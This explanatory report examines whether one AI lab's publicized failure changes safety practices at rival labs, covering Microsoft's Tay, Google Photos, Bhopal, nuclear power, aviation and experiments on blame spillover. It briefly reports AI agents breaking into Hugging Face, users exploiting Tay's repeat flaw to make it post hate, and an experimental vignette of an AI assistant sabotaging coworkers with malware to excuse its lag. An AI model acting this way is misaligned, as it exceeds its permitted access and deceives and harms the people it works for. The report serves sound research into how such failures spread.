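# How One AI Lab's Publicized Failure Changes Safety Practices at Other Labs

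## What a publicized failure is and how its effect on other labs can be judged

A publicized failure is harmful or embarrassing behavior by an AI system that the general press reports, naming the company responsible. The system may be publicly released or still in testing, like the OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The company usually restricts or repairs the system. It is harder to tell whether competitors change their own systems in response, mostly because companies rarely explain why they changed a safety practice.

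The competitors are AI labs, companies that train and release large AI models. The main ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose research arm Google DeepMind builds the Gemini models; Meta, the owner of Facebook; and xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes Grok. Microsoft now sells products that run on OpenAI's models, but in 2016 it was releasing its own chatbots, including Tay, which came out long enough ago that its aftermath is visible.

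### Microsoft's Tay

Microsoft put the chatbot Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Tay imitated a 19-year-old American girl, according to *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (2025). Engineers trained it on anonymized public data and some material by professional comedians, and expected it to learn the rest from its users, according to a retrospective article in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. Tay did learn from them, and within hours it was tweeting support for Nazis and insults aimed at women and Black people, as the news agency AFP reported in *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016). Much of this came from a crude flaw that users quickly learned to exploit. Tay would repeat what people said to it, as Metz and Collins later explained in *To give AI the gift of gab, Silicon Valley needs to offend*.

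Microsoft's chatbot Tay lasted 16 hours, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline after Twitter users warp it*. Microsoft deleted most of its posts, but screenshots kept circulating. In its first statement, quoted in a Reuters report that the South China Morning Post carried, Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by some users and said it was "making adjustments." A critic in Fortune (2016) thought Microsoft should have made adjustments earlier, and said it could have blocked a list of terms, narrowed the range of replies, or had people check Tay's posts for the first few days. The hazard was already known. A Washington Post feature on the site Gadgets 360 (2016) recalled that an IBM researcher had once fed the Urban Dictionary, a catalogue of slang, to the company's Watson system, which picked up the slurs. The team had to remove the dictionary.

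Microsoft gave a fuller response in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), a blog post by a corporate vice president that opened with an apology. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) reviewed the company responses in the AI Incident Database for *From Incidents to Insights* and found very few official ones, including this post. They criticized Microsoft for promising to "iterate" on the technology without telling the public what it had learned or would do differently. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Tay accidentally went back online a week after its launch, and Microsoft had to remove it again.

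Change did follow inside Microsoft, although the evidence for it is late and partly self-serving. *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now* (Mollman, 2023) reports that in February 2023 the company's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, called Tay "one of the catalyzing events" for its work on responsible AI. Scott was speaking seven years after Tay, in the week Microsoft launched a new chatbot in its Bing search engine, and had good reason to present the failure as a useful lesson. Better evidence comes from nearer the time, in guidelines for any company building a chatbot that Microsoft (2018) published in November 2018. They advise, for example, keeping a pizza-ordering bot away from race, gender, religion and politics. But the announcement credits lessons from two other Microsoft products, the assistant Cortana and the chatbot Zo, and does not mention Tay.

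Other companies are even less well documented. Google is the best candidate. Its researchers spent years on a chatbot named Meena, and some employees worried about the risks because of what had happened to Tay, according to a Wall Street Journal report, Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Google's leadership refused to release even a limited version because, according to a former product manager, Meena did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. Those principles came in 2018 after two controversies, according to a Washington Post report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023). Employees had protested against a Pentagon drone contract, and the public had disliked a demonstration of Duplex, a system that phoned restaurants without disclosing that it was a bot. So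 although Tay worried some Google employees, the principles that stopped Meena's release had other origins.

The clearest documented influence is at Facebook. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021), by a team from Facebook's AI research group and several other institutions, sorts chatbot failures into three types. It calls the type in which the system itself produces harmful content the "Instigator (Tay) effect." The team also released software checks that researchers can run before deciding whether to release a model. Other researchers built on the classification, according to *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022). A competitor's failure thus influenced how people at another company tested chatbots, but this took five years and the tests were voluntary. When Meta's chatbot BlenderBot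 made racist remarks in August 2022, the company defended it and left it up, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

Tay's failure seems to have raised awareness more than it changed practice. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organizations about attacks on their machine-learning systems. Ten named data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a system learns from, as the attack that would hurt them most. The interviewers, who worked at Microsoft, suspected that Tay's fame was the reason, and one financial technology firm mentioned Tay by name. Yet 22 of the 25 organizations that gave a usable answer lacked the right tools to secure their systems, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Most of the 28 used AI in fields such as security and health care, so the interviews are only indirect evidence about labs.

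### What can change after a failure

"Change" covers at least four different things, and a company can do one of them without touching the others:

- The model's behavior, which the company alters with different training data or further training.
- The product's restrictions: a filter, a usage limit, a withdrawn feature. The model underneath may be exactly as it was.
- The company's written policy, which also covers products that do not exist yet.
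- Rules from outside, meaning laws, regulations and court orders.

Companies tend to change the product first because that is quickest. A patch is a quick change to one product that stops a specific failure, and Google Photos is a clear example. In 2015 a software developer, Jacky Alciné, found that the app had labeled photos of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas." Google stopped the app from labeling anything as a gorilla and promised to fix the problem. Eight years later, New York Times reporters tested the app with 44 images for the article *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas* (2023). The app found cats and kangaroos, but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. A Google spokesman said the benefit of the label did not outweigh the risk of harm, and Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group, had supported removing it "at least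 for a while." The patch prevented the insult, but it left users unable to tell whether Google had repaired the recognition software.

A reactive change is a change in safety practice that a company makes because of a failure. An anticipatory policy is a rule that a company writes before a failure, setting out what it will test for and what it will do about the result. One response can include both, as when a firm fixes its own fault and then writes a general rule from the experience. Siva Kumar and colleagues recount a Microsoft example that is older and better than Tay. In July 2001 a computer worm, Code Red, exploited a single-line error in Microsoft's web server software. The following January, Microsoft stopped all new software development for two months and paired its developers with security experts to look for known security bugs. This reactive work led to the Security Development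 Lifecycle, a standing set of checks for software not yet written.

The checks also spread. By 2020, 122 organizations, including Google, IBM and Facebook, used some form of them. This is an example of an industry norm, a practice that most leading companies follow and are criticized for omitting, whether or not a law requires it. (The account comes from Microsoft employees, who could be expected to think well of the checks.) AI labs have norms in this sense too, but a company can drop a norm that no law requires. Belli (2026) makes this argument from experience at Twitter in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*. Around 2017 social media companies began to give outside researchers access to internal data, but no US law secured that access, and the companies could end it whenever they liked. Belli had also co-founded what became Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, which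 Elon Musk disbanded in November 2022. Some executives now ask for outside rules. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called in October 2026 for global regulation of AI, with incident reports and an emergency brake, as Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk*.

### Four questions for each case

Failures differ so much that comparing them takes some fixed questions. Tay gives a first set of answers.

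1. How fast did the firm act? Microsoft withdrew Tay in 16 hours and published its chatbot guidelines more than two and a half years later. Speed is mostly a measure of patches. A firm can be very quick with the patch and never get to the policy.

2. Did rivals have the same flaw? If they did not, they had nothing to fix, and their inaction means little. After Tay they fairly plainly did. Nearly two years later Alex Lebrun, who worked on conversational systems at Facebook's Paris laboratory, told Metz and Collins that roughly one response in a thousand from the new generation of chatbots would be racist, aggressive or otherwise unwanted.

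3. Did rivals change before an embarrassment of their own? A company that acts only after its own scandal is reacting to that scandal. Google's decision to keep Meena in-house passes this test, whatever the mix of motives. The Russian company Yandex does not pass: it released a chatbot that gave racist and pro-violence answers, an incident that Richards and colleagues describe. Nor do the makers of Luda, a later chatbot that Dinan and colleagues found open to the same kind of provocation as Tay.

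4. Did a written norm or law follow? Tay led to no law, and Richards and colleagues point out that no existing regulation applied to it. Microsoft's guidelines were voluntary, for Microsoft as much as for anyone else.

### Why a rival's later change does not prove influence

The third question matters most for learning between labs, but it is easy to overestimate a failure's influence when answering it. If one company has a scandal and a competitor tightens the same feature some months later, the scandal may not have caused the change.

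Google Photos again shows how hard it is to tell whether one company's failure changed another's practices. When the New York Times reporters tried the same searches on competing apps, Apple Photos also failed to find most primates, though it did well with other animals. The Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS* states flatly that Apple learned from Google's mistake and "simply copied their fix." That may be true, but Apple could equally have found the same fault in its own testing. Apple declined to comment, and the reporters wrote only that it "appeared" to have disabled the search. Amazon's app returned a whole range of primates in a search for gorillas, so the episode evidently did not push every competitor to the same patch.

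A lab may also have started the work before the failure. Facebook's researchers and others had published methods for making chatbots less offensive in 2019 and 2020, well before Dinan and colleagues named a category after Tay. If a lab releases a filter a month after another lab's scandal, it probably began developing the filter before the scandal. The scandal may have moved the release date, which would be a real effect, but a much smaller one than it appears from outside.

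Law can produce the same pattern. Dinan and colleagues wrote that the European Union's proposed AI regulation, along with growing public attention to responsible research, had made questions of testing and safe release "more urgent than ever." Labs that sell in the same markets face the same legal deadlines, so they would change their practices at about the same time even if none followed the news about the others.

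Companies can also improve at the same time because they share a supplier. If several build on one model, a fault in it appears in all their products, and one repair by the supplier removes it from all of them. An outsider who saw the companies improve together might think they had learned a lesson. Ten of the 28 organizations that Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed bought machine learning as a service from a large provider, and one respondent said security was the provider's job. Shared training data can also give several companies the same fault, though not the same repair, since many chatbots of that period learned to talk from the same Twitter and Reddit conversations.

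Timing can also make a real effect easy to miss. Outsiders can't see a lab quietly shelve a product, and the public learned only years later, from former employees, why Google had held back Meena. Caution can fade too. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn't Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* reported that in late 2022 Google executives were still telling staff that releasing chatbots too quickly could damage the company's reputation. ChatGPT was hugely successful, and within weeks Google had declared a "code red" and proposed a "green lane" to shorten its safety reviews. Someone judging whether Google had learned from Tay would have said yes in 2021 and no in early 2023. A document from the period, or testimony from an employee with direct knowledge, would be better evidence than timing if it gave the other company's failure as the reason for a particular decision.

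Famous failures are also a biased sample. Richards and colleagues warn that the AI Incident Database depends on press reports, almost all of them in English, and that the press prefers surprising or controversial stories. A handful of people submit a large share of the entries. The best-known cases are therefore those in which the company, and probably its rivals, faced the most pressure to respond, so they are a poor guide to what happens after an ordinary failure. The sample also leaves out most near misses. Years after the gorilla episode, Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, and the company rushed to fix the problem before any customer had the product. A study of influence should include this kind of learning, but this case became public only because a former Google employee told a reporter.

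## Why rivals might or might not learn from one firm's failure: theory and older industries

AI labs disclose little about why they change their practices, so theories of how competitors learn from each other are better tested in older industries. Chemical companies, nuclear operators, airlines and rocket launch providers have decades of recorded failures, and researchers have studied what happened afterward. The theories make different predictions, and some of the results conflict.

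### Reasons for a rival to change

The simplest reason a firm might learn from a rival's failure is that the failure gives it information. If a competitor's product goes wrong, the firm can find the same weakness in its own product and fix it without having an accident first. Improving because of another organization's failure is called vicarious learning. Anne Miner of the University of Wisconsin and three colleagues looked for it in about 50 failures and near-failures from 33 industry histories. According to UW–Madison's announcement of the study (2000), individual firms sometimes learned from other firms' failures, and a failure could also strongly drive learning across a whole industry.

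Self-protection is another reason to learn from a rival's failure. Firms that outsiders cannot easily tell apart have a shared reputation, which King, Lenox and Barnett named the reputation commons in 2002. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, by Barnett and King, cites evidence from financial economics that one firm's failure can hurt its rivals. When one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell by 1 percent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company doing the recall. A firm that loses money when a competitor fails has some reason to help prevent the next failure.

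A government may also force a rival to change. The political scientist Thomas Birkland developed focusing-event theory in the 1990s to explain how disasters affect policy. A focusing event is sudden, fairly rare and harmful, and the public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time. It pushes a problem up the government's agenda and gives groups that already wanted a rule a chance to push for it. If the rule passes, it also covers firms that drew no lesson from the event. In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Two years later the US Congress passed a law requiring factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, and the government publishes the reports. But an event can get plenty of attention without leading to a rule, as happened with Tay.

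Learning and outside pressure can also work at the same time. According to *No Firm Is an Island*, a study of how organizations learn from failure, people in other organizations try to learn from a serious failure while bodies that act on the whole industry draw their own lessons and press everyone to change.

### Reasons for a rival to do nothing

Each firm wants the industry's reputation to recover but would prefer that other firms do the work, which is a free-rider problem. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, says this problem arises because the consequences of failed self-regulation often fall on the whole industry rather than on a single firm.

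A rival may even gain from the failure, since it can attract customers who leave the embarrassed firm and advertise itself as the safe choice without changing anything. General Motors' losses suggest that rivals don't always benefit, because investors apparently took the recalls as bad news for the other carmakers too.

Managers can also decide that another lab's failure doesn't apply to them because their own model is different. This is always partly true, since labs' models differ in training data, filters and users. It is also convenient, because checking their model for the same problem would take up engineers' time.

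Competition makes all of this worse. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, argued that AI companies could end up investing less in safety than they themselves would like. Suppose the first company to build a system gets the largest reward, and safety work takes time. If one company cuts its safety work to move faster, its competitors can expect to fall behind, so they cut theirs too. They all end up in roughly the positions they would have had anyway, but with riskier products.

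Drug companies also race to market, but they don't generally compete by cutting safety. Askell and colleagues think this is because regulation, liability and customers make failures expensive in established industries. They expected those pressures to be weaker for AI because buyers have trouble judging how safe a model is, and much of the harm may fall on people who are not customers. Their argument assumes at least a moderate advantage to going first, which they acknowledge may not exist.

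They set out the choice as a game between two companies. A company cooperates if it keeps up an acceptable level of safety investment, and defects if it doesn't. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the other company cooperating. Its payoff is *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if only the other company cooperates, and *d* if neither does. It should cooperate when

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

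Askell and colleagues don't apply this to publicized failures, but it suggests that a failure could make a rival either more or less likely to cooperate. If the rival learns that neglecting safety can hurt a company more than it had thought, *c* and *d* fall and cooperation looks better. But the news may also reveal that the company that failed had been neglecting safety all along. Then *p* falls, and a company that expects no cooperation usually has less reason to cooperate itself.

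### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an incident would cost a lab $500 million and that a $5 million fix would halve the chance of one. If the lab puts the chance at 1 percent, its expected loss is $5 million. The fix would save half of that, $2.5 million, so the lab declines it. Then a rival has an incident of the same kind, and the lab raises its estimate to 4 percent. The fix is now worth $10 million, so the lab buys it. The fix is worth more than it costs whenever the lab's estimate is above 2 percent.

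A lab's managers may fail to act on this lesson even if they accept that the rival's incident might apply to their own model. Suppose they put the chance that it does at one in four. Their estimate becomes 1.75 percent (a quarter of 4 percent plus three quarters of 1 percent), and they decline the fix. They would adopt it only if they put that chance above one in three.

In a reputation commons of five labs, an incident at any one of them might also cost each of the other four $200 million. The total damage is then $1.3 billion, so even at a 1 percent chance the fix is worth $6.5 million to the industry, more than it costs. But the lab that pays for it still gets only $2.5 million of the benefit, and the other $4 million goes to its competitors, so no lab buys it. All five would be better off if they all bought the fix, because each would pay $5 million and get back $6.5 million, with $2.5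 million coming from its own fix and $1 million from each of the others.

| The lab's estimate of its own risk | Value of the fix to the lab | Value to all five labs | Does the lab pay $5 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (before the rival's incident) | $2.5 million | $6.5 million | No |
| 1.75% ("we are probably different") | $4.4 million | $11.4 million | No |
| 4% (after the rival's incident) | $10 million | $26 million | Yes |

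So a shared reputation alone does not get anyone to act. The lab changes its decision if it raises its estimate of its own risk, or if someone can penalize it for doing nothing. At a 1 percent risk, a fine of more than $2.5 million would be enough if inspectors always noticed the missing fix. If they noticed it half the time, the fine would have to exceed $5 million.

### Rockets, railroads and drugs

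Some of the best-known numbers on learning from failure come from space launches. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. They used logistic regression, a method that in this case estimates how an organization's record changes the odds that its next launch will fail. Organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. A year later, organizations also retained 89 percent of what they had learned from a failure, but only 34 percent of what they had learned from a success. ("Knowledge" here is a quantity estimated by the statistical model, so nobody actually tested what the engineers remembered.)

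These results are about organizations' own failures, which organizations were not very good at recognizing. In 2002 a piece of insulation broke off the space shuttle Atlantis and damaged a booster. The mission succeeded, and there was little investigation, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). A few months later the same kind of fault destroyed the shuttle Columbia and killed its crew of seven. This time investigators went through 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. NASA overlooked a warning from its own shuttle, so it seems optimistic to expect one company to act on a warning from another company's product, although a publicized failure is at least easy to recognize as a failure.

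Joel Baum and Kristina Dahlin tested learning from other firms more directly in 2007, using the accident costs of large American freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. A railroad whose accident rate was close to the level it aimed for learned mainly from its own experience. When the rate was well above or below that level, the railroad learned less from its own experience and more from other railroads'. If labs behave the same way, a lab whose safety record is about what its managers expect will pay the least attention to a rival's scandal.

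Firms also don't always learn from each other's failures. The Space Review describes a Titan rocket that broke up about 40 seconds after liftoff because a chafed wire had briefly cut power to its guidance system. The system reset its clock and repeated a maneuver meant for the start of the flight, which put too much strain on the rocket. A chafed wire had also caused the failure of a Delta rocket in 1986, more than 12 years earlier. Different manufacturers built the two rockets, and NASA launched one and the Air Force the other, but both took off from the same base.

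A firm that becomes more careful may not stay that way. UT Austin's *Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) reports that drug companies that had a serious error with a drug between 1997 and 2004 applied for fewer patents and did more testing afterward, but that this caution declined over time. In the worked example, the lab's estimate would fall from 4 percent back to below 2. The drug companies were reacting to their own errors, and I would be surprised if caution prompted by another firm's error lasted longer.

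### The chemical industry after Bhopal

Bhopal is probably the closest older parallel to a publicized AI failure, because the public blamed the whole industry for one company's accident. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. People did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

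Barnett and King used share prices to measure the shared damage. They studied 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, excluding Bhopal, and tracked the shares of 735 firms with chemical operations for five days after each one. Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3 percent. The drop was about 1.1 percent in the five years after Bhopal and almost nothing from 1990 on. Barnett and King acknowledge that losses this small may not have moved the industry to act, and they think firms were more worried about another large accident.

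The industry responded in October 1989, nearly five years after Bhopal, when the Chemical Manufacturers Association required its roughly 180 member companies to join a program called Responsible Care. The program had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to have a program for reducing waste, for example, but didn't specify how much waste to cut. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. When King and Lenox wrote about the program a decade later, the association had never expelled a company for failing to meet the requirements, and a board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." Antitrust law was part of the reason, since it limits the penalties that competitors can agree to impose on each other.

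King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because Congress had required toxic-release reports after Bhopal. They used data on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. Members of the program tended to be bigger and better known than other firms, and they polluted more than expected for the size and type of their plants. After the program began, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn outsiders' attention to the companies that had not joined. Across the industry, toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. Publishing the figures may have contributed more to that drop than the program did, although the study didn't test this.

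One objection is that companies chose whether to join. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that a company might join because it was having trouble cutting pollution and wanted help, which would make the program look worse than it was. They corrected for this by using facts about a company's other plants, which could affect its decision to join but should not affect pollution at the plant in question. The program still performed poorly after the correction. The published version, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, covers 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants, an increase about equal to the reduction the industry normally made in four years.

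But the program looks better on accidents, the kind of failure that happened at Bhopal. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3 percent. A different method of matching members with non-members gave an estimate of 0.66 accidents prevented. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, but both estimates show fewer accidents. Members may have worked on the kind of failure that gets into the newspapers and neglected others. For AI, this would mean that a scandal makes rivals safer in one respect, but we can infer little from it about the rest of their safety work.

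Responsible Care began requiring its members to get third-party certification in 2005. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Accidents are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that outside audits will make self-regulation work.

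The program still appears to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that after 1989 an accident at a member company did less harm to other firms' shares. They think this was because members were more open with the public. Companies gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising and helped members respond quickly when something went wrong. A shared reputation doesn't necessarily lead to shared improvement, because a trade association can protect its members, as King and Lenox put it, "by working to influence perception rather than the problem itself."

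### Nuclear power and aviation

American nuclear operators did better and acted faster. The Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania had a partial meltdown in March 1979, and by the end of that year the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspection teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant and grade how well the operator runs it. INPO's founding chairman later said the accident had made every license holder "a hostage of each other licensee," according to Barnett and King.

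King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who credited INPO with greatly reducing the risk of accidents, and they list some advantages it had over Responsible Care. It had fewer companies to deal with, and regulation limited economic competition between them, so an operator had less to lose by helping a rival. Most importantly, it had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. INPO twice showed the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet," a role the fine would play in the worked example.

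But the evidence for INPO's success is weaker than the evidence for Responsible Care's failure. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries, nearly every firm usually joins a self-regulation program at the same time, so researchers have no non-members to compare with members. Government regulators also tightened requirements after Three Mile Island. INPO probably helped, but nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to it.

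The National Transportation Safety Board, a US agency independent of the aviation industry, investigates plane crashes. It can demand records and examine the wreckage, and it publishes its findings and recommendations. The board can't order an airline to make changes, but the Federal Aviation Administration can, and its directives apply to every American operator of the aircraft in question. US law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes cooperating less risky for companies.

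Aviation also has a way of learning from near misses, which it adopted after an especially clear case of one airline failing to learn from another. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same crash on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting system for pilots from every airline. Desai, co-author of the launch study, names airlines as an industry that has learned from its failures. Better aircraft have also made flying safer, so investigation doesn't explain all of the improvement, but the reporting system does pass one airline's bad experience on to the others.

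### Which of these conditions AI labs meet

Nuclear power and aviation had investigators or inspectors with access to the evidence, and a regulator that could act on what they found. In nuclear power, INPO also had inspectors from competing companies, who could recognize a badly run plant. AI labs have some of these arrangements.

Outsiders mostly need a lab's consent to get access. Labs sometimes let outside evaluators test a model before release or look into an incident afterward, but no standing body investigates AI failures the way the safety board investigates crashes. Laws in California and the European Union require labs to report some serious incidents. That is useful, but a company's report on itself is closer to Responsible Care than to a crash investigation.

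AI labs have barely begun to inspect each other. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models and published the results, which was unusual for competitors. Neither examined how the other trained its models or used them internally. Leading labs also share some safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but it doesn't inspect its members and report bad grades to a regulator, as INPO could.

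Sanctions are stronger in Europe than in the United States. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers. The US government can pressure labs, but no federal statute requires them to hold an operating license like a nuclear plant's. Like nuclear operators, labs are few, so they should be able to watch each other fairly easily. But labs compete much harder for customers, and Askell and colleagues expected cooperation to be difficult under such competition.

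Much of the pressure on rivals therefore has to come from publicity. King and Lenox thought the press and campaign groups might act as enforcers if they knew enough to judge individual companies. For some AI failures they do, because a reporter can ask five chatbots the same dangerous question but can't walk into a chemical plant and measure its emissions. A fault in how a lab trains its models or supervises its internal agents is much harder to check from outside, so competitors are under less pressure to fix it.

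## Experiments and market studies on whether blame spreads to other AI firms

A competitor's failure gives a lab a reputational reason to respond only if people partly blame that lab too, as they blamed other chemical companies after Bhopal. Psychologists have tested whether harm done by one AI system makes people think worse of AI systems in general, and it mostly does. The much smaller body of finance research on share prices after AI failures suggests that investors mostly punish the firm at fault. All of these studies measure opinions or prices, and none tracked what rival companies did afterward.

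### Judging all AIs by one

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, ran two online experiments with American participants, about 720 in one and 684 in the other. Each person read about an office assistant that does calculations, looks things up and summarizes information. In one version, the assistant downloads malicious software onto company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind. This disrupts coworkers' work just before a deadline, and many employees get scolded. In a neutral version, the assistant downloads ordinary software by the standard procedure and nothing goes wrong. About half the participants read that the assistant was an AI, and the rest read that it was human.

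Participants then rated both the assistant and its group from 1 to 7 on how likely each was to do wrong, for example by breaking the law after an authority figure had told it not to, and how likely each was to do good, for example by saving someone at some risk to itself. They also rated, on the same scale, whether each deserved moral concern.

In the experiment with 720 people, the assistant had no name and the group was either chatbot assistants or human personal assistants. The sabotage made people think worse of both groups, and the difference between the two effects on the wrongdoing scale was not statistically significant. It explained about 13 percent of the variation in how likely people thought the group was to do wrong, 6 percent for doing good and 2 percent for moral concern. (These are values of partial eta-squared, which leaves out variation explained by the other factors in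 the experiment. By the usual rule of thumb, 13 percent is close to a large effect and 2 percent is small.)

The double standard appeared in the other experiment. Manoli and colleagues named the assistant Ezal, which people in a pilot study had placed between human-sounding names like Jordan and machine-sounding ones like XZ103. Participants now rated AIs in general and humans in general. When Ezal was an AI, the sabotage made people think worse of all AIs, but when Ezal was human it had no significant effect on their view of humanity. The average wrongdoing ratings were:

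| Who participants rated | After the neutral act | After the sabotage | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unnamed chatbot | 2.63 | 4.53 | 1.90 |
| Chatbot assistants in general | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| The unnamed human assistant | 2.67 | 5.30 | 2.63 |
| Human assistants in general | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| Ezal, as an AI | 2.38 | 5.17 | 2.79 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Ezal, as a human | 2.70 | 5.58 | 2.88 |
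| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

The AI that did the damage always got more blame than its group. The rating of chatbot assistants in general rose 63 percent as much as the chatbot's own, while the rating of all AIs rose 39 percent as much as Ezal's. The spillover was therefore smaller relative to the blame on Ezal, but this may not be due to the name, because the group was also broader and participants were comparing AIs with humans. The effect on AIs in general was smaller on the other two scales. Their rating fell by 0.22 points for doing good and by 0.63 for moral concern.

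Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as much alike but humans, their own group, as varied. They didn't test this explanation. They also suggest that people have too little experience with AI to hold settled views about it, in which case the spillover may weaken as people get used to telling chatbots apart.

### Algorithmic transference

Two years earlier, *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reported a similar pattern for honest mistakes. In 13 experiments, mostly about government benefits, with 3,724 participants, people generalized an algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than they generalized a person's failure to other people. The title is the term for this tendency.

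In one experiment, 205 people read a news story, adapted from a real one, about an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy. The state recalculated her home care and cut it from 56 hours a week to 32. Some participants read that an algorithm had done the calculation, and others that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to make a mistake. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. Similar experiments with a nationally representative sample and with people who worked or had trained in technology found gaps of about the same size, roughly a third of a standard deviation.

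The gap might arise because people expect algorithms to make more mistakes, so Longoni and colleagues told 502 participants that 35 to 40 percent of all such calculations were wrong, whether a person or an algorithm did them. The gap remained, at 5.44 against 4.77. Participants also thought algorithms were more alike than people were, and this belief statistically accounted for most of the gap. Their scores on a 16-question test of AI knowledge made no difference.

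Every participant in these experiments read about a failure. The results therefore show that an algorithm's mistake lowers opinion of other algorithms more than a person's mistake lowers opinion of other people, but not how large either drop was. Manoli and colleagues could measure the drop because they included a neutral version of their story, but they studied sabotage rather than an honest mistake.

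Later experiments extend these results, but not to rival labs. In *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024), people used several algorithms for prediction tasks, and bad performance by one made them less willing to use unrelated ones. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a single simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. If they rated its accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. They also changed their minds only about half as fast as the evidence justified, so one bad answer may not do lasting damage.

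*Digital Companionship* (2025) examines whether people's attitudes toward two real products, ChatGPT and the companion chatbot Replika, carry over to other AI systems. But those attitudes formed through regular use, not in reaction to a scandal. The most useful experiment would tell people about a failure at one company, such as OpenAI, and then ask what they think of Anthropic and Google, but none of these studies did that.

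### Whether a lab can keep the blame away

In the Ezal experiment, blame spread to other AIs even when the AI at fault had a name. But Ezal was an invented assistant with no company behind it, and people may have firmer opinions of ChatGPT or Claude.

Longoni and colleagues also tested brands in a further experiment with 299 people. Participants read that an algorithm, a person or a brand had miscalculated unemployment benefits, then rated how likely another algorithm, person or brand was to make the same mistake. The average ratings were 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. Participants mostly attributed the brand's mistake to human decisions, which may be why they generalized it less. If so, news that a company skipped its safety tests would hurt its rivals less than news that a chatbot said something terrible.

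Longoni and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Roehm and Tybout, which found that a brand scandal spreads to competitors when the company, or the thing that went wrong, is typical of the industry. For example, a scandal about Burger King's hamburger meat could hurt Wendy's. By that logic, a failure of ChatGPT, the best-known chatbot, should harm other labs more than a failure of an obscure chatbot would.

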